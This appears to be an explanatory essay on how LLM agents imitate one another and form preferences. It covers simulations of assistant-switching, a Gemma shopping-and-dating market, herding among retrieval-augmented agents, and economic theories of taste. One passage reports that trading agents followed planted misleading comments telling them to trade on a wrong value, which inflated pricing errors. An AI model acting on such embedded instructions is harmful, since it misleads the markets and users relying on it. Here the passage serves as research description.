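Copying could help more if agents preferred successful peers, another possibility that Rogers left out. Researchers who study how behaviour spreads over many generations often use a formula for this called the Fermi rule, after a similar formula in physics. Agent *i* meets a random agent *j*, compares their payoffs πᵢ and πⱼ, and copies *j* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

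This is the same S-shaped curve that described how agents respond to a majority, but it uses the difference in payoff instead of the majority's lead. Here *b* measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At *b* = 0, every agent copies half the time, whatever the other agent earns.

Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 meets one that earns 0.8 and decides whether to copy it. With *b* = 1, the probability of copying is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or 57 per cent. If the higher earner decides instead, the probability is 43 per cent. A single meeting therefore favours the more successful behaviour only slightly, but the advantage adds up over many meetings. With *b* = 10, the two probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) explains that only the product of *b* and the payoff scale affects the result, so the units matter as much as *b*.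 If the payoffs were 50 and 80, the lower earner would be practically certain to copy the higher earner even with *b* = 1.

The rule ignores whether the copier would earn as much as the agent it copies. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, point out that when agents differ, for example in wealth or in the costs they face, copying a successful peer can make the copier worse off. They also prove that in certain social dilemmas, rules that compare payoffs between agents cap how often agents cooperate. Agents can exceed this cap if they instead compare their current payoff with what they themselves would earn by switching.

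### What happens when users copy successful assistants?

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the Fermi rule to simulate 512 users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Selfish or Collective. The models had written strategies for each attitude beforehand and turned them into code, so the simulation didn't need to call them for every move.

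The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64, with 20 rounds per game:

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, an agent also keeps or contributes 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the shared resource game, agents harvest from a stock that recovers if they show restraint and can collapse if they don't.

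After at least four games, each user compared payoffs with another random user and decided by the Fermi rule whether to adopt that user's model and attitude. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and *b* was 1, so the probability of copying always lay between 27 and 73 per cent. Users also had a small chance of changing their model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues repeated this for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100 generations over 100 runs. In the table, welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest:

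| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs did not affect copying, about half of the users would be Collective on average. In groups of 64, copying successful users reduced the Collective users below that share in all three games by spreading the Selfish attitude, and welfare was low. In groups of four, copying spread the Selfish attitude strongly only in the collective risk game. Once half of the group contributes in that game, further contributions are wasted, but the Collective assistants often kept contributing.

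Willis and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to group selection. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four has only Collective members, while a group of 64 almost never does. All-Collective groups can earn so much that other users copy their members, even though Collective agents tend to earn less than Selfish agents in mixed groups.

The payoffs in the public goods game also make selfishness more tempting in a large group. Each point contributed becomes 2 points, of which the contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

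Copying also favoured the models whose selfish strategies were worst for the group. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies still cooperated fairly often, and groups made up entirely of them did well, whereas groups dominated by GPT's Selfish strategies came close to the lowest possible welfare. Yet 65 per cent of users in groups of 64 ended up with Selfish GPT assistants, and 16 per cent with Selfish Gemini ones.

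Increasing the number of games per generation hardly changed the results. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users further. But the simulation assumes that users switch assistants by this rule, and no language model or real user decided whom to copy. It also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and the assistants could not communicate or recognise one another.

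The effect of copying can depend on the group's other rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines copying of higher earners with punishment and a group limit on harvesting. In a simulation with simple programmed agents, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment. They report that punishment and social learning can also produce cooperation among language-model agents, which read about their peers' results instead of copying by formula.

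### When the copier gains and the group loses

Copying can raise an agent's own reward but lower the group's when it replaces a search that would have benefited others. In Rogers's example, this happens once more than 47 per cent of the group copies. If 60 per cent copy, a searcher who switches to copying earns about 7.8 instead of 7, but the other copiers together lose more than the switcher gains because their information becomes older. Sensible agents would go back to searching once copying earned them less than 7, so the group would never do worse than it would without copying. GPT-OSS agents in the bandit experiment did not go back to searching in this way and earned a fifth less than solo agents, although most of the arms they copied were better than their own.

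The group also loses when agents copy behaviour that benefits them at others' expense. In a public goods group of 64, an agent that keeps its point instead of contributing it gains 0.97 points per round, while the other 63 lose a total of 1.97. More searching would not solve this, since agents would still find that keeping the point earns more. Copying successful peers more accurately would make it worse, because the selfish behaviour would spread faster.

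## Can seeing what others buy create demand?

The appeal of a handbag, unlike the payout from a slot machine arm, can depend partly on who else carries one. Agents that watch one another shop might therefore come to want things that few of them would have bought alone.

Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their simulation of shopping and first dates to test whether seeing what others buy can create demand. Fifty agents, all running on Gemma 3 27B, played residents of Los Angeles. Each had a life story, one cheap item of clothing and some cash. The poor agents had about $500 on average, and the rich ones had more than $100,000.

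### Shopping by day and dating by night

Each simulated day had three parts:

1. In five rounds of trading, the agents bid for food, clothing, gadgets and accessories, and seller agents set their asking prices. The goods ranged from street tacos to Rolex watches.
2. Each agent read about three events from its own life, such as a day at work. An agent with no food read that it was starving.
3. In the evening, each agent went on a date with a new partner. It first read a description of the scene, which mentioned one item that the partner was wearing. The program drew this item at random from the partner's clothes and accessories. The two then talked, and each agent stored the conversation and its thoughts about it.

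The simulation lasted five days, so by the last day's trading each agent had been on four dates and read about four items. Agents in the control condition only traded, for the same 25 rounds. Cross and colleagues also tried a version with the daily events but no dates. Agents in that version shopped much like those in the control condition, so the daily events don't explain the difference that dates made.

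They ran each condition ten times. The table gives the share of purchases and bids that went to expensive status goods, such as designer handbags:

| Condition | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

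Because these figures are shares, they show that agents with dates shifted their purchases towards status goods, but not whether those agents bought more in total.

Without dates, prices mostly stayed flat, although the asking price of a Chanel handbag slowly fell. With dates, the handbag's price jumped on the second day, after the first evening out, and in the same run a Beanie Baby soft toy went from $9 to $200. The most expensive item differed from run to run, as one would expect from a cascade, because the items that agents happen to buy early are the ones their dates see. But a MacBook also became much more expensive in the run with the $200 Beanie Baby, although no description of a date mentioned a computer, so some of the price rises had another cause.

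### Did higher prices make the goods more attractive?

A Veblen good is one that people want more of because it costs more. To look for such goods, Cross and colleagues estimated each item's price elasticity, the percentage change in demand that goes with a 1 per cent rise in price. Food had an elasticity of −3.08, so a price 10 per cent higher went with about 25 per cent less demand. Gadgets had an elasticity of −4.22. The exception was the Labubu, a collectible doll that became a worldwide craze in 2025. Its elasticity was +1.45, so a price 10 per cent higher went with about 15 per cent more demand.

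A positive elasticity like this can arise even if every agent would rather pay less. Suppose ten agents want the doll on the second day, when sellers ask $30, and 27 want it on the fifth, when sellers ask $60. Demand has risen 2.7-fold while the price has doubled, so the elasticity is about 1.4. But the price may have risen only because more agents had seen the doll and wanted it.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the elasticity whether prices or demand rose first, so they ran the simulation again with all prices held at their starting level. If agents wanted status goods because prices were rising, demand should have collapsed. Instead, status goods rose to 48 per cent of purchases and 45 per cent of bids. Cross and colleagues conclude that social contagion, rather than the cost of the goods, drives the demand.

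The increase from 35 to 48 per cent is weak evidence for this, because agents would be expected to buy more of the goods anyway when prices were held down. Cross and colleagues themselves suggest that rising prices had put the goods beyond some agents' budgets. Both conditions included dates, so comparing them can't show the effect of dates.

Something about the dates did increase demand. The better evidence for this is the difference between 48 per cent and the 21 per cent in the market without dates. The exact comparison would have been a run with fixed prices and no dates, but there was none. This matters less because prices hardly rose in the market without dates. Agents there could buy a Chanel handbag for its starting price or less, and they still bought fewer status goods.

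Fixing the prices also leaves open whether demand depends on a high price. A Rolex held at its starting price still costs far more than an ordinary watch, so it can still advertise wealth. The control therefore shows that demand doesn't depend on rising prices. Testing whether a high price matters would require selling the Rolex for the price of an ordinary watch.

It is doubtful that the doll is a Veblen good. If demand for status goods is at least as strong in the fixed-price run, rising prices are unlikely to be what attracts agents to the doll. Medium- and high-quality clothing and accessories as a group had a price elasticity of −6.64, so demand for them reacted more sharply to price than demand for food did. The doll's positive result, significant at the 5 per cent level, could also be luck, because it was picked out from a whole catalogue of items.

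### Famous names and first dates

Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag", because Gemma was trained on a lot of text about Chanel and Rolex, and a date might only remind an agent of their prestige. Dates still increased the status goods' share of purchases by 11 percentage points, compared with 14 for the real brands, so the effect doesn't depend on a famous name.

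However, the invented goods had the same price levels as the real ones and similar advertising text, so an agent could easily tell that a handbag was a luxury. Even without dates, agents chose the invented status goods almost as often as the real ones. The control rules out knowledge of particular brands as the only cause, but not a general association between luxury goods and romance that the model learned in training.

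That association could matter a lot, because people dress up for first dates. An agent with a date every evening might buy a better jacket even if it never learned what anyone else wore. The dates also kept clothes in the agents' memories. Fashion came up in 85.6 per cent of the dates, and agents mentioned specific items in 48.8 per cent. Much of the talk was critical of consumer culture, and agents discussed whether people were "trying too hard". No run had dates without a visible item, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a partner's handbag from the effect of going on a date.

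It also doesn't separate copying from being reminded of a product. In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) separated the two in an experiment with restaurant customers. When they told diners which five dishes were the most popular, demand for those dishes rose by 13 to 20 per cent. When they named a few dishes as samples without mentioning popularity, demand did not rise significantly, so diners were responding to what others had ordered and not just to seeing a dish's name. The equivalent test for the dating agents would put the same handbag on a poster in the restaurant.

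The simulation randomly picks which of the partner's items an agent sees, so it already contains part of a better test. Two agents whose partners own the same watch and handbag may see different items. If the one that saw the watch then bids more for watches, a general wish to dress up can't be the reason. The poster would still be needed to rule out the effect of merely mentioning an item.

### Influencers, donations and reposts

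In another test, Cross and colleagues extended the simulation to ten days. On the sixth day they introduced new goods and "influencer" agents, which went on dates with the other agents. They instructed the influencers to call mainstream luxury inauthentic and to praise either "hipster" goods or streetwear. In an example run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera received 54 bids on the tenth day, by far the most of any item, and sold for $3,150 to $6,100. With streetwear influencers, hipster goods attracted little interest, while a designer sneaker sold for up to $3,400.

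Demand for the hipster goods depended on which influencers were present, so the goods' novelty can't explain it. But these agents were acting on praise, which is closer to advertising than to noticing what a partner wears. Criticism also had less effect than praise. Chanel handbags still sold for $2,000 to $3,900, even though the influencers had told agents that such goods were inauthentic.

Dates also affected choices outside shopping. Agents could give a large donation under their own name, give a small one anonymously, or refuse. They chose the public donation 35 per cent of the time with dates and 26 per cent without. In a social media task, agents chose to repost a political video meant to provoke outrage 42 per cent of the time with dates and 29 per cent without. Reposts of harmless videos, such as those about cake decorating, stayed below 3 per cent, so the agents had not just become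 more active.

These tests isolate imitation less well than the market did. In the condition with dates, an agent that donated publicly might read that a friend had called it "incredibly generous", and one that reposted a political video might gain likes or lose a follower. Agents in the control condition received no such reactions. The change could therefore come from approval of the agent's own choice rather than from what others chose.

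A final pair of tests compared the Los Angeles agents with agents playing people from Kerala, India. When asked to pick a colour for a social media banner, the Kerala agents chose green more than 70 per cent of the time without any contact with one another. Dates raised this share further. Most of the agreement existed before any agent had seen another's banner, so an observer who saw only the final result, with nearly every banner green, might wrongly attribute it all to fashion.

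### The reflection problem

Economists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Manski (2006) contrasts two explanations for why members of a group behave alike: an endogenous effect, in which a person becomes more likely to do something because it is common in the group, and a correlated effect, in which the members face similar circumstances.

Suppose 20 per cent of shopping agents in a cool city buy an electric fan, and 60 per cent do in a hot city. The weather could account for the whole difference. But it could also be that only 10 per cent in the cool city and 30 per cent in the hot one would buy a fan on their own, and that copying adds half of whatever share the group reaches. This gives 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60, exactly the same figures. In general, if *b* is the share that would buy without copying and β is the strength of copying, the group's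 share *m* satisfies

*m* = *b* + β*m*, so *m* = *b* / (1 − β)

An observer who sees only *m* can't work out β, because a higher *b* and a lower β give the same result.

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) calls the difficulty of inferring influence from a group's average behaviour the reflection problem. It is like watching a person and their mirror image move together and asking which one causes the other to move. Manski found that the inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group. Even then, success depends on how the factors that define the groups relate to the factors that directly affect behaviour. For example, if the groups are defined by how hot the weather is, and hot weather also makes people buy fans, knowing the groups doesn't help.

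With language-model agents, researchers can measure *b* directly by having each agent decide alone. If 30 per cent buy a fan when deciding alone and 60 per cent buy one when they can see what the others buy, β must be 0.5.

### Demand from agents that share a model

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person. Each agent chose one of eight products after seeing their prices, ratings and review counts, but not what other agents had bought.

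Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness watch, 45 per cent of the time, while the other two language models each chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If every shopper used Claude, the Fitbit would dominate the market and might seem to be in fashion, even though no shopper had copied another. If shoppers were divided equally among the three language models, the Fitbit's share would be about 32 per cent, so a mix of models would reduce the concentration without removing it.

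Demand can also change suddenly without copying. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the new version preferred different products and favoured the top row of the page instead of the bottom. If millions of shopping agents received such an update overnight, sales could shift by morning in a way that resembles a craze.

Real customers would give their agents more varied instructions than "a typical person". Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, expect agents' demand to be more uniform than human demand, because models trained on similar data tend to reproduce average patterns. They add that different models, more random answers and detailed user profiles could all make demand more varied. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test how much variety user profiles would restore.

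Allouah and colleagues also measured how shopping agents respond to one social signal, the number of reviews. They randomised prices, ratings, review counts, badges and page positions, so that a product's review count was unrelated to its quality. For a product with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of reviews raises the chance to 12.9 per cent with Claude, 13.6 per cent with Gemini and 15.6 per cent with GPT-4.1. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* likewise found that agents' choices shifted substantially when the researchers varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges.

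A response of this size would not sustain an undeserved lead. If two identical products had 900 and 100 reviews, the first would, according to the formula, get 71 per cent of the next sales to Claude agents, 75 per cent to Gemini agents and 84 per cent to GPT-4.1 agents. These figures are all below its 90 per cent share of past reviews, so that share would fall if customers left reviews in proportion to sales.

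The lead can grow, however, if the shop also displays the popular product in the top row and the other one in the bottom row. The popular product's share of the next sales then rises to 81 per cent with Gemini, 89 per cent with Claude and 94 per cent with GPT-4.1. These figures apply the formula beyond the range it was tested on, because Allouah and colleagues changed the review counts only moderately. But they show how a ranked list could turn mild imitation into a cascade, much as ranking the songs by popularity increased herding in the music experiments.

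### Agents that read the same documents

Trading agents often use retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) varied how many of these documents the agents had in common. The agents traded cryptocurrencies using past minute-by-minute prices. They all saw the same market data and had no contact with one another.

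The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when they shared no documents. It rose steadily as they shared more, reaching 0.41 when all their documents were the same. The agents' combined holdings also fluctuated more, but average profits did not consistently improve.

No agent knew what the others were doing, so none could follow them, although Song describes the result as herding. The experiment shows how much similarity can arise without any imitation. The correlation was low when the agents had separate documents, so seeing the same prices wasn't enough to make them act alike.

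*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for similarities in how different models trade. Seven models responded separately to 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then checked whether the remaining parts went in the same direction. They did so more often in pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

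Averaging over more agents doesn't remove the part they share, as with the correlated estimates from copies of one model. The variance of the remaining parts was 0.021 for a single model, and even an unlimited number of such models would only roughly halve it. The link with ability is less certain than it looks from the p-values, because the 21 pairs all came from the same seven models and so are not independent.

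Whether such similarity does harm depends on what the agents read. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language-model agents gradually replaced traders that bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as more agents joined. When every agent instead read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error in a market made up only of agents was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The agents did not need to copy one another to produce these errors. Part of the increase was obedience to a misleading instruction, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

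### When joining others pays

Matching others can also pay in itself, as it does for users of a messaging app. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, illustrate this with six scholars who may attend a conference. Scholar *i* values the trip itself at *i*, gains β for each of the *N* others who attend, and pays a price *p*:

*U* = *i* + β*N* − *p*

Suppose β is 0.5 and *p* is 4.4. Scholars 3 to 6 should then attend. Scholar 3 meets three others and gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. Scholar 2 would meet four others and lose 0.4, so should stay home. If all six expect this outcome, it happens. Economists call this a fulfilled expectation equilibrium.

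In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) had six agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models play the game. Each agent predicted the attendance without seeing the others' current decisions. Agents with no record of earlier rounds made scattered predictions that had little to do with the price. Agents with a record came closer to the equilibrium if prices changed steadily and the benefit of others attending was small (β = 0.25). When that benefit was large (β = 0.75) and prices rose, they kept expecting too many people, which the researchers call "AI optimism". At a price where only one scholar should attend, they expected about four.

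The larger experiment in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, which ran 50 agents on GPT-5, makes optimism a less convincing explanation. Without a record of earlier rounds, the agents expected too many participants at high prices but too few at low ones. An agent that guesses near the middle of the range whatever the price would make both errors.

The typical error was 6.7 participants with β = 0.25 and 14.0 with β = 0.75. Much of this increase could come from the multiplier 1 / (1 − β), which also appeared in the example with fans. In this version of the game, the equilibrium number of participants is about (50 − *p*) / (1 − β), so raising the price by 1 removes about 1.3 participants when β is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.75. An agent that misjudges the effect of price will therefore be further off when β is high, even if it understands the benefit of company equally well.

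When prices rose steadily, a long record reduced the error to 2.2 participants with the weaker effect and 5.2 with the stronger one. With the stronger effect, the error was still 13.9 when prices swung up and down before settling. Agents seem to have learned more from a simple trend than from the logic of the game.

Neither experiment isolates imitation. The attendance figures in an agent's record rose and fell with the price, and higher attendance changed the payoff. An agent that joined after a well-attended round may have been following the others, reacting to the price or calculating its own benefit. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to show agents different attendance figures at the same price, and include a version in which agents gain nothing from others attending.

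### A year on a social network of agents

The reflection problem is hardest to avoid when researchers can only observe. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. All members of this social network are agents, and each one remembers its past actions and decides for itself when to post, reply or follow someone.

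Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were already similar to theirs. Sociologists call this homophily, and it makes connected agents alike even without influence. To test whether influence also played a part, Hashemi and Macy measured how similar two agents were at different times after they connected. The similarity grew sixfold in a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that started without a personality description, so similar starting descriptions can't be the whole cause.

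Influence would produce this, but other processes could too. Connected agents may read the same trending posts, or all agents on the site may be drifting towards one style. Hashemi and Macy also found that a program for detecting machine-written text recognised the agents' posts more easily as time went on, which makes such a drift plausible. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same months would help, because a drift across the whole site would affect both. But the comparison would not rule out shared interests that led two agents to connect and later took them in the same direction.

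Information about an agent's neighbours also improved predictions of its political leaning. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the score rose from 64.2 with the agent's starting description alone to 69.2 with its neighbours' posts and opinions. Homophily would also improve the prediction, so the increase doesn't establish that neighbours influenced the agent. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive and say that establishing causes would take experiments.

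### Designs that isolate imitation

An experiment isolates imitation if two groups of agents differ only in what they learn about others' choices. The randomised review counts meet this condition, as do the restaurant's popularity rankings when compared with the list of sample dishes. For whole populations, the song experiment comes closest, because the same agents chose from the same songs with and without counts. The dating market changes several things at once, but a few more runs could separate them:

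| What agents read before shopping | What a rise in demand for the handbag would show |
|---|---|
| They went on a date, with no clothes described | Dates make agents want to dress up |
| They went on a date and saw the handbag on a poster | Mentioning the handbag is enough |
| They went on a date and the partner carried the handbag | Agents copy, if demand rises more than it does with the poster |

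All three runs would need the same fixed prices, and the market without dates would be the baseline. The program would have to stop the agents from bringing up clothes in the first run, or at least count how often they did. Repeating the runs with other models would show whether the effect is limited to Gemma.

If agents wanted an item more after seeing it on a partner than on a poster, that would show only that one agent copies another. To test whether copying builds into a cascade, researchers could compare markets where partners wear what they have bought with markets where the program assigns their clothes at random. Agents would see others' belongings in both, but one agent's purchase could lead to the next only in the first. If the most wanted item varied more from run to run when partners wore their own purchases, that would show that purchases were leading to more purchases.

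## How does a preference formed by exposure differ from a fixed utility function?

An agent that copies a partner's choice of handbag may not have changed what it values. It may have concluded that the bag is well made, or it may always have wanted to match others and only now learned what they carry. Exposure forms a preference in the strict sense only if watching others changes how the agent ranks the options themselves.

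### Four explanations for one copied choice

Suppose an agent buys a canvas bag when it shops alone, but buys a designer bag after four dates with partners who carried one.

The agent may have treated the partners' choices as evidence. Suppose it cares only about quality, and values the canvas bag at 6 and the designer bag at 10 if it is well made and 0 if it isn't. If the agent initially thinks these two cases are equally likely, the designer bag has an expected utility of 5. If the partners' choices raise the probability of good quality to 70 per cent, the expected utility rises to 7 and the agent switches. Its utility function hasn't changed, because a well-made designer bag is still worth 10 to it. Agents in the theory of informational cascades reason this way.

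The utility function may also be fixed but include other people's choices:

*u*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + *J* × *s*(*x*)

Suppose an agent values option *x* at *v*(*x*) + *J* × *s*(*x*), where *v*(*x*) is what the option is worth by itself, *s*(*x*) is the share of people who choose it, and *J* is how much the agent values matching them. Let *v* be 6 for a canvas bag and 5 for a designer bag, and let *J* be 4. If half of the people the agent meets carry the designer bag and none carry canvas, the designer bag is worth 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 and the canvas bag is still worth 6, so the agent switches to the designer bag. Neither *v* nor *J* has changed, so the agent would return to canvas if people stopped carrying the designer bag.

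Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, called this kind of extra demand the bandwagon effect. According to Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Bandwagons and Market Demand*, he argued that a consumer's limited income eventually stops demand from responding to other people's purchases. This limit doesn't apply when agents copy opinions, because a repost or a vote costs nothing.

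Economists such as Brock and Durlauf (2001) add a random element to choices of this form. In suitable units, the probability of choosing the designer bag is then

*P* = (1 + tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*))) / 2

where *m* is the designer bag's lead in popularity, *b* = *J*/2, and *h* is the difference in *v* between the bags divided by *J*. In the example this gives 73 per cent. It is the same formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to agents choosing between opinions. Those agents therefore behaved as if they had a fixed taste for agreement, but the fit doesn't show that they had one, because other processes can produce the same curve.

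Exposure may instead change the taste. If every sighting of the designer bag adds 0.5 to its worth to the agent, four sightings raise it from 5 to 7. The agent would now choose the bag even if it had always known the bag's quality and nobody else carried one. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, defines preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour, but similarly requires a changed preference to explain what people do outside the setting that produced it. Otherwise, they may just be responding to that setting's incentives. He cites a 1965 experiment in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on matters remote from the tasks, such as the individual's place in society.

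Finally, the agent may store no value for either bag. It reads its situation and its memories and predicts what it would do next:

*a* ~ *p*(*a* | context, memories)

The agent draws its action *a* from probabilities that depend on the text in its context. Four memories of designer bags in that text make another designer bag a more likely continuation.

| Explanation | What the dates change | What stays the same |
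|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent's belief about quality | The worth of a well-made bag |
| Social utility | How many people the agent has seen with the bag | *v* and *J* |
| Changed taste | The worth of the bag itself | The rule by which exposure changes it |
| Pattern completion | The text the agent reads | The model's weights |

### How pattern completion leads to a choice

The idea of choice without utility comes from a theory of human behaviour that models people as if their brains contained a language model. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out the theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and developed it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). Several of these researchers also worked on the dating simulation.

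In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. She doesn't need a memory to keep her from eating a plate, because the network's weights already encode that plates are inedible. This process never assigns a numerical value to either fruit, as a utility function would.

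For less obvious choices, the theory describes a person as answering three questions, which it takes from the political scientists March and Olsen. In simplified form, they are:

1. What is going on here?
2. Who am I?
3. How do people like me usually act in these circumstances?

Each answer becomes part of the text that the next answer is based on. The shopping agent might answer that it is buying accessories, that it is someone who enjoys evenings with stylish people, and that such a person buys the designer bag. Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe how information leads to an action. They don't claim that people literally ask themselves the questions.

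The second answer can turn past behaviour into a preference. Someone who remembers many happy hours of listening to Mongolian folk music and few of listening to electronic dance music concludes that they are the kind of person who prefers folk music, and chooses it next time. They may have started listening to it only because their family played it at home.

A convention, in this theory, is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The theory's test for sensitivity to convention is to replace an agent's usual greeting, "hello", with "duck duck duck" in all its memories. An agent that is sensitive to convention should then say "duck duck duck", and replacing a larger fraction of the memories should make the new greeting more likely. The same test would work on the shopping agent by putting canvas bags into its memories of one, two, three or all four dates. But the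 test doesn't show why an agent copies, because one that treats bags as evidence, or values matching others, would respond in the same direction.

Agents that learn from precedent can miss compromises when people disagree. Suppose half of a community ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. B is nobody's last choice, but an agent that sees only what people pick will never see it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that learning only the extremes could cause polarisation.

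For a language-model agent, unlike a person, the formula *a* ~ *p*(*a* | context, memories) is true by construction, because the program produces an answer by sampling from that distribution. The agent could still have a utility function, since the network might compute something like a utility for each option on the way to its probabilities. The formula describes only the inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show whether the network does this.

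### Rationality as something learned

People sometimes list their options, work out the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues treat this as a procedure that people learn and apply where their community expects it. For example, journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who skips the cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

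Expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows, don't know some of the trade-offs in a bow's design. When asked why they build bows as they do, most of the makers in one study gave reasons such as "it is the Hadza way". They are following what their elders taught them, though an outside observer could describe their work as optimisation.

An agent can also act like a maximiser because its prompt contains a goal. Given the text "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", a network trained on business writing continues with actions that tend to raise profits. The goal is part of the context, so the agent would pursue a different goal if that sentence changed.

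This works only if the network can find the right action. Hansen and Lee's trading agents were instructed to maximise profit and still missed the trades where following the crowd would have paid. Leibo and colleagues allow for such failures, which they attribute to a weak network or a bad chain of reasoning. A defender of utility theory could equally say that the traders wanted profit and calculated badly.

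### Can tastes stay the same while choices change?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. In their account, people keep wanting the same things, but the cost of getting them changes.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. A person who hears a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, and they explain this without a change in taste. In their account, the person wants musical appreciation and produces it from listening time and accumulated skill, which they call consumption capital. Suppose an hour of free time is worth $20. A beginner gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour, at a cost of $10 each. With experience, the same hour yields 4 units, at $5 each. The person consumes more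 appreciation because it has become cheaper, while the utility function stays the same.

On this account, experience increases listening time only if demand responds strongly to the time each unit takes, a prediction that doesn't follow from "tastes changed". Say the beginner wanted 10 units, which took 5 hours. Once experience halves the time per unit, a person who wants 30 units listens for 7.5 hours, but one who wants only 15 listens for 3.75. With heroin, use makes each later dose less effective, so the same pleasure requires more of the drug. Addicts therefore take more if their demand for the pleasure hardly falls as the dose it requires rises. A tax should then reduce consumption of harmful addictive goods only a little, and consumption of beneficial ones a lot.

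For fashion, the underlying want is social distinction. Stigler and Becker write a person's distinction as the sum of what their surroundings contribute and what they contribute themselves:

*R* = *D* + *h*

Suppose *D* is 4 and *h* is 6. When other people buy the new handbag, they gain distinction partly at this person's expense, and *D* falls to 2. The person now has to contribute 8 to get back to 10, and may copy the others by buying the handbag too, without any change in taste. The account also explains why fashion concentrates on goods that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, such as clothes, rather than on goods like car pistons.

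Even when people buy a good because it is expensive, they need not have acquired a new taste. Bagwell and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, show that under certain conditions, luxury brands of no better quality can sell at higher prices to people who want to advertise their wealth. Cross and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that theories of rational choice struggle to explain such demand. Their better objection is that these models don't explain why a population settles on one particular status symbol, such as the Labubu doll, when other goods cost about as much.

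Stigler and Becker's approach can explain the dating market. On this account, agents have always wanted distinction, and they learn from dates that a designer bag supplies it. Suppose a $300 bag seems to supply 3 units of distinction before the dates and 6 afterwards. The cost of a unit falls from $100 to $50, so the agent buys more. But this explanation treats almost everything that people ordinarily call taste in handbags as knowledge of what brings distinction, and the only preference it keeps fixed is a very abstract one.

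### What each theory takes from outside

Leibo and colleagues object that rational-choice theories can't make predictions until someone specifies the utilities. In the handbag example, a researcher has to decide that agents want distinction and how much they want it compared with food. Small changes in these numbers can reverse a result, and researchers usually have little evidence for choosing them. The objection is to rational choice in general, but it applies to Stigler and Becker because their theory uses experience to explain how people become good at enjoying music, but not why they value musical appreciation at all.

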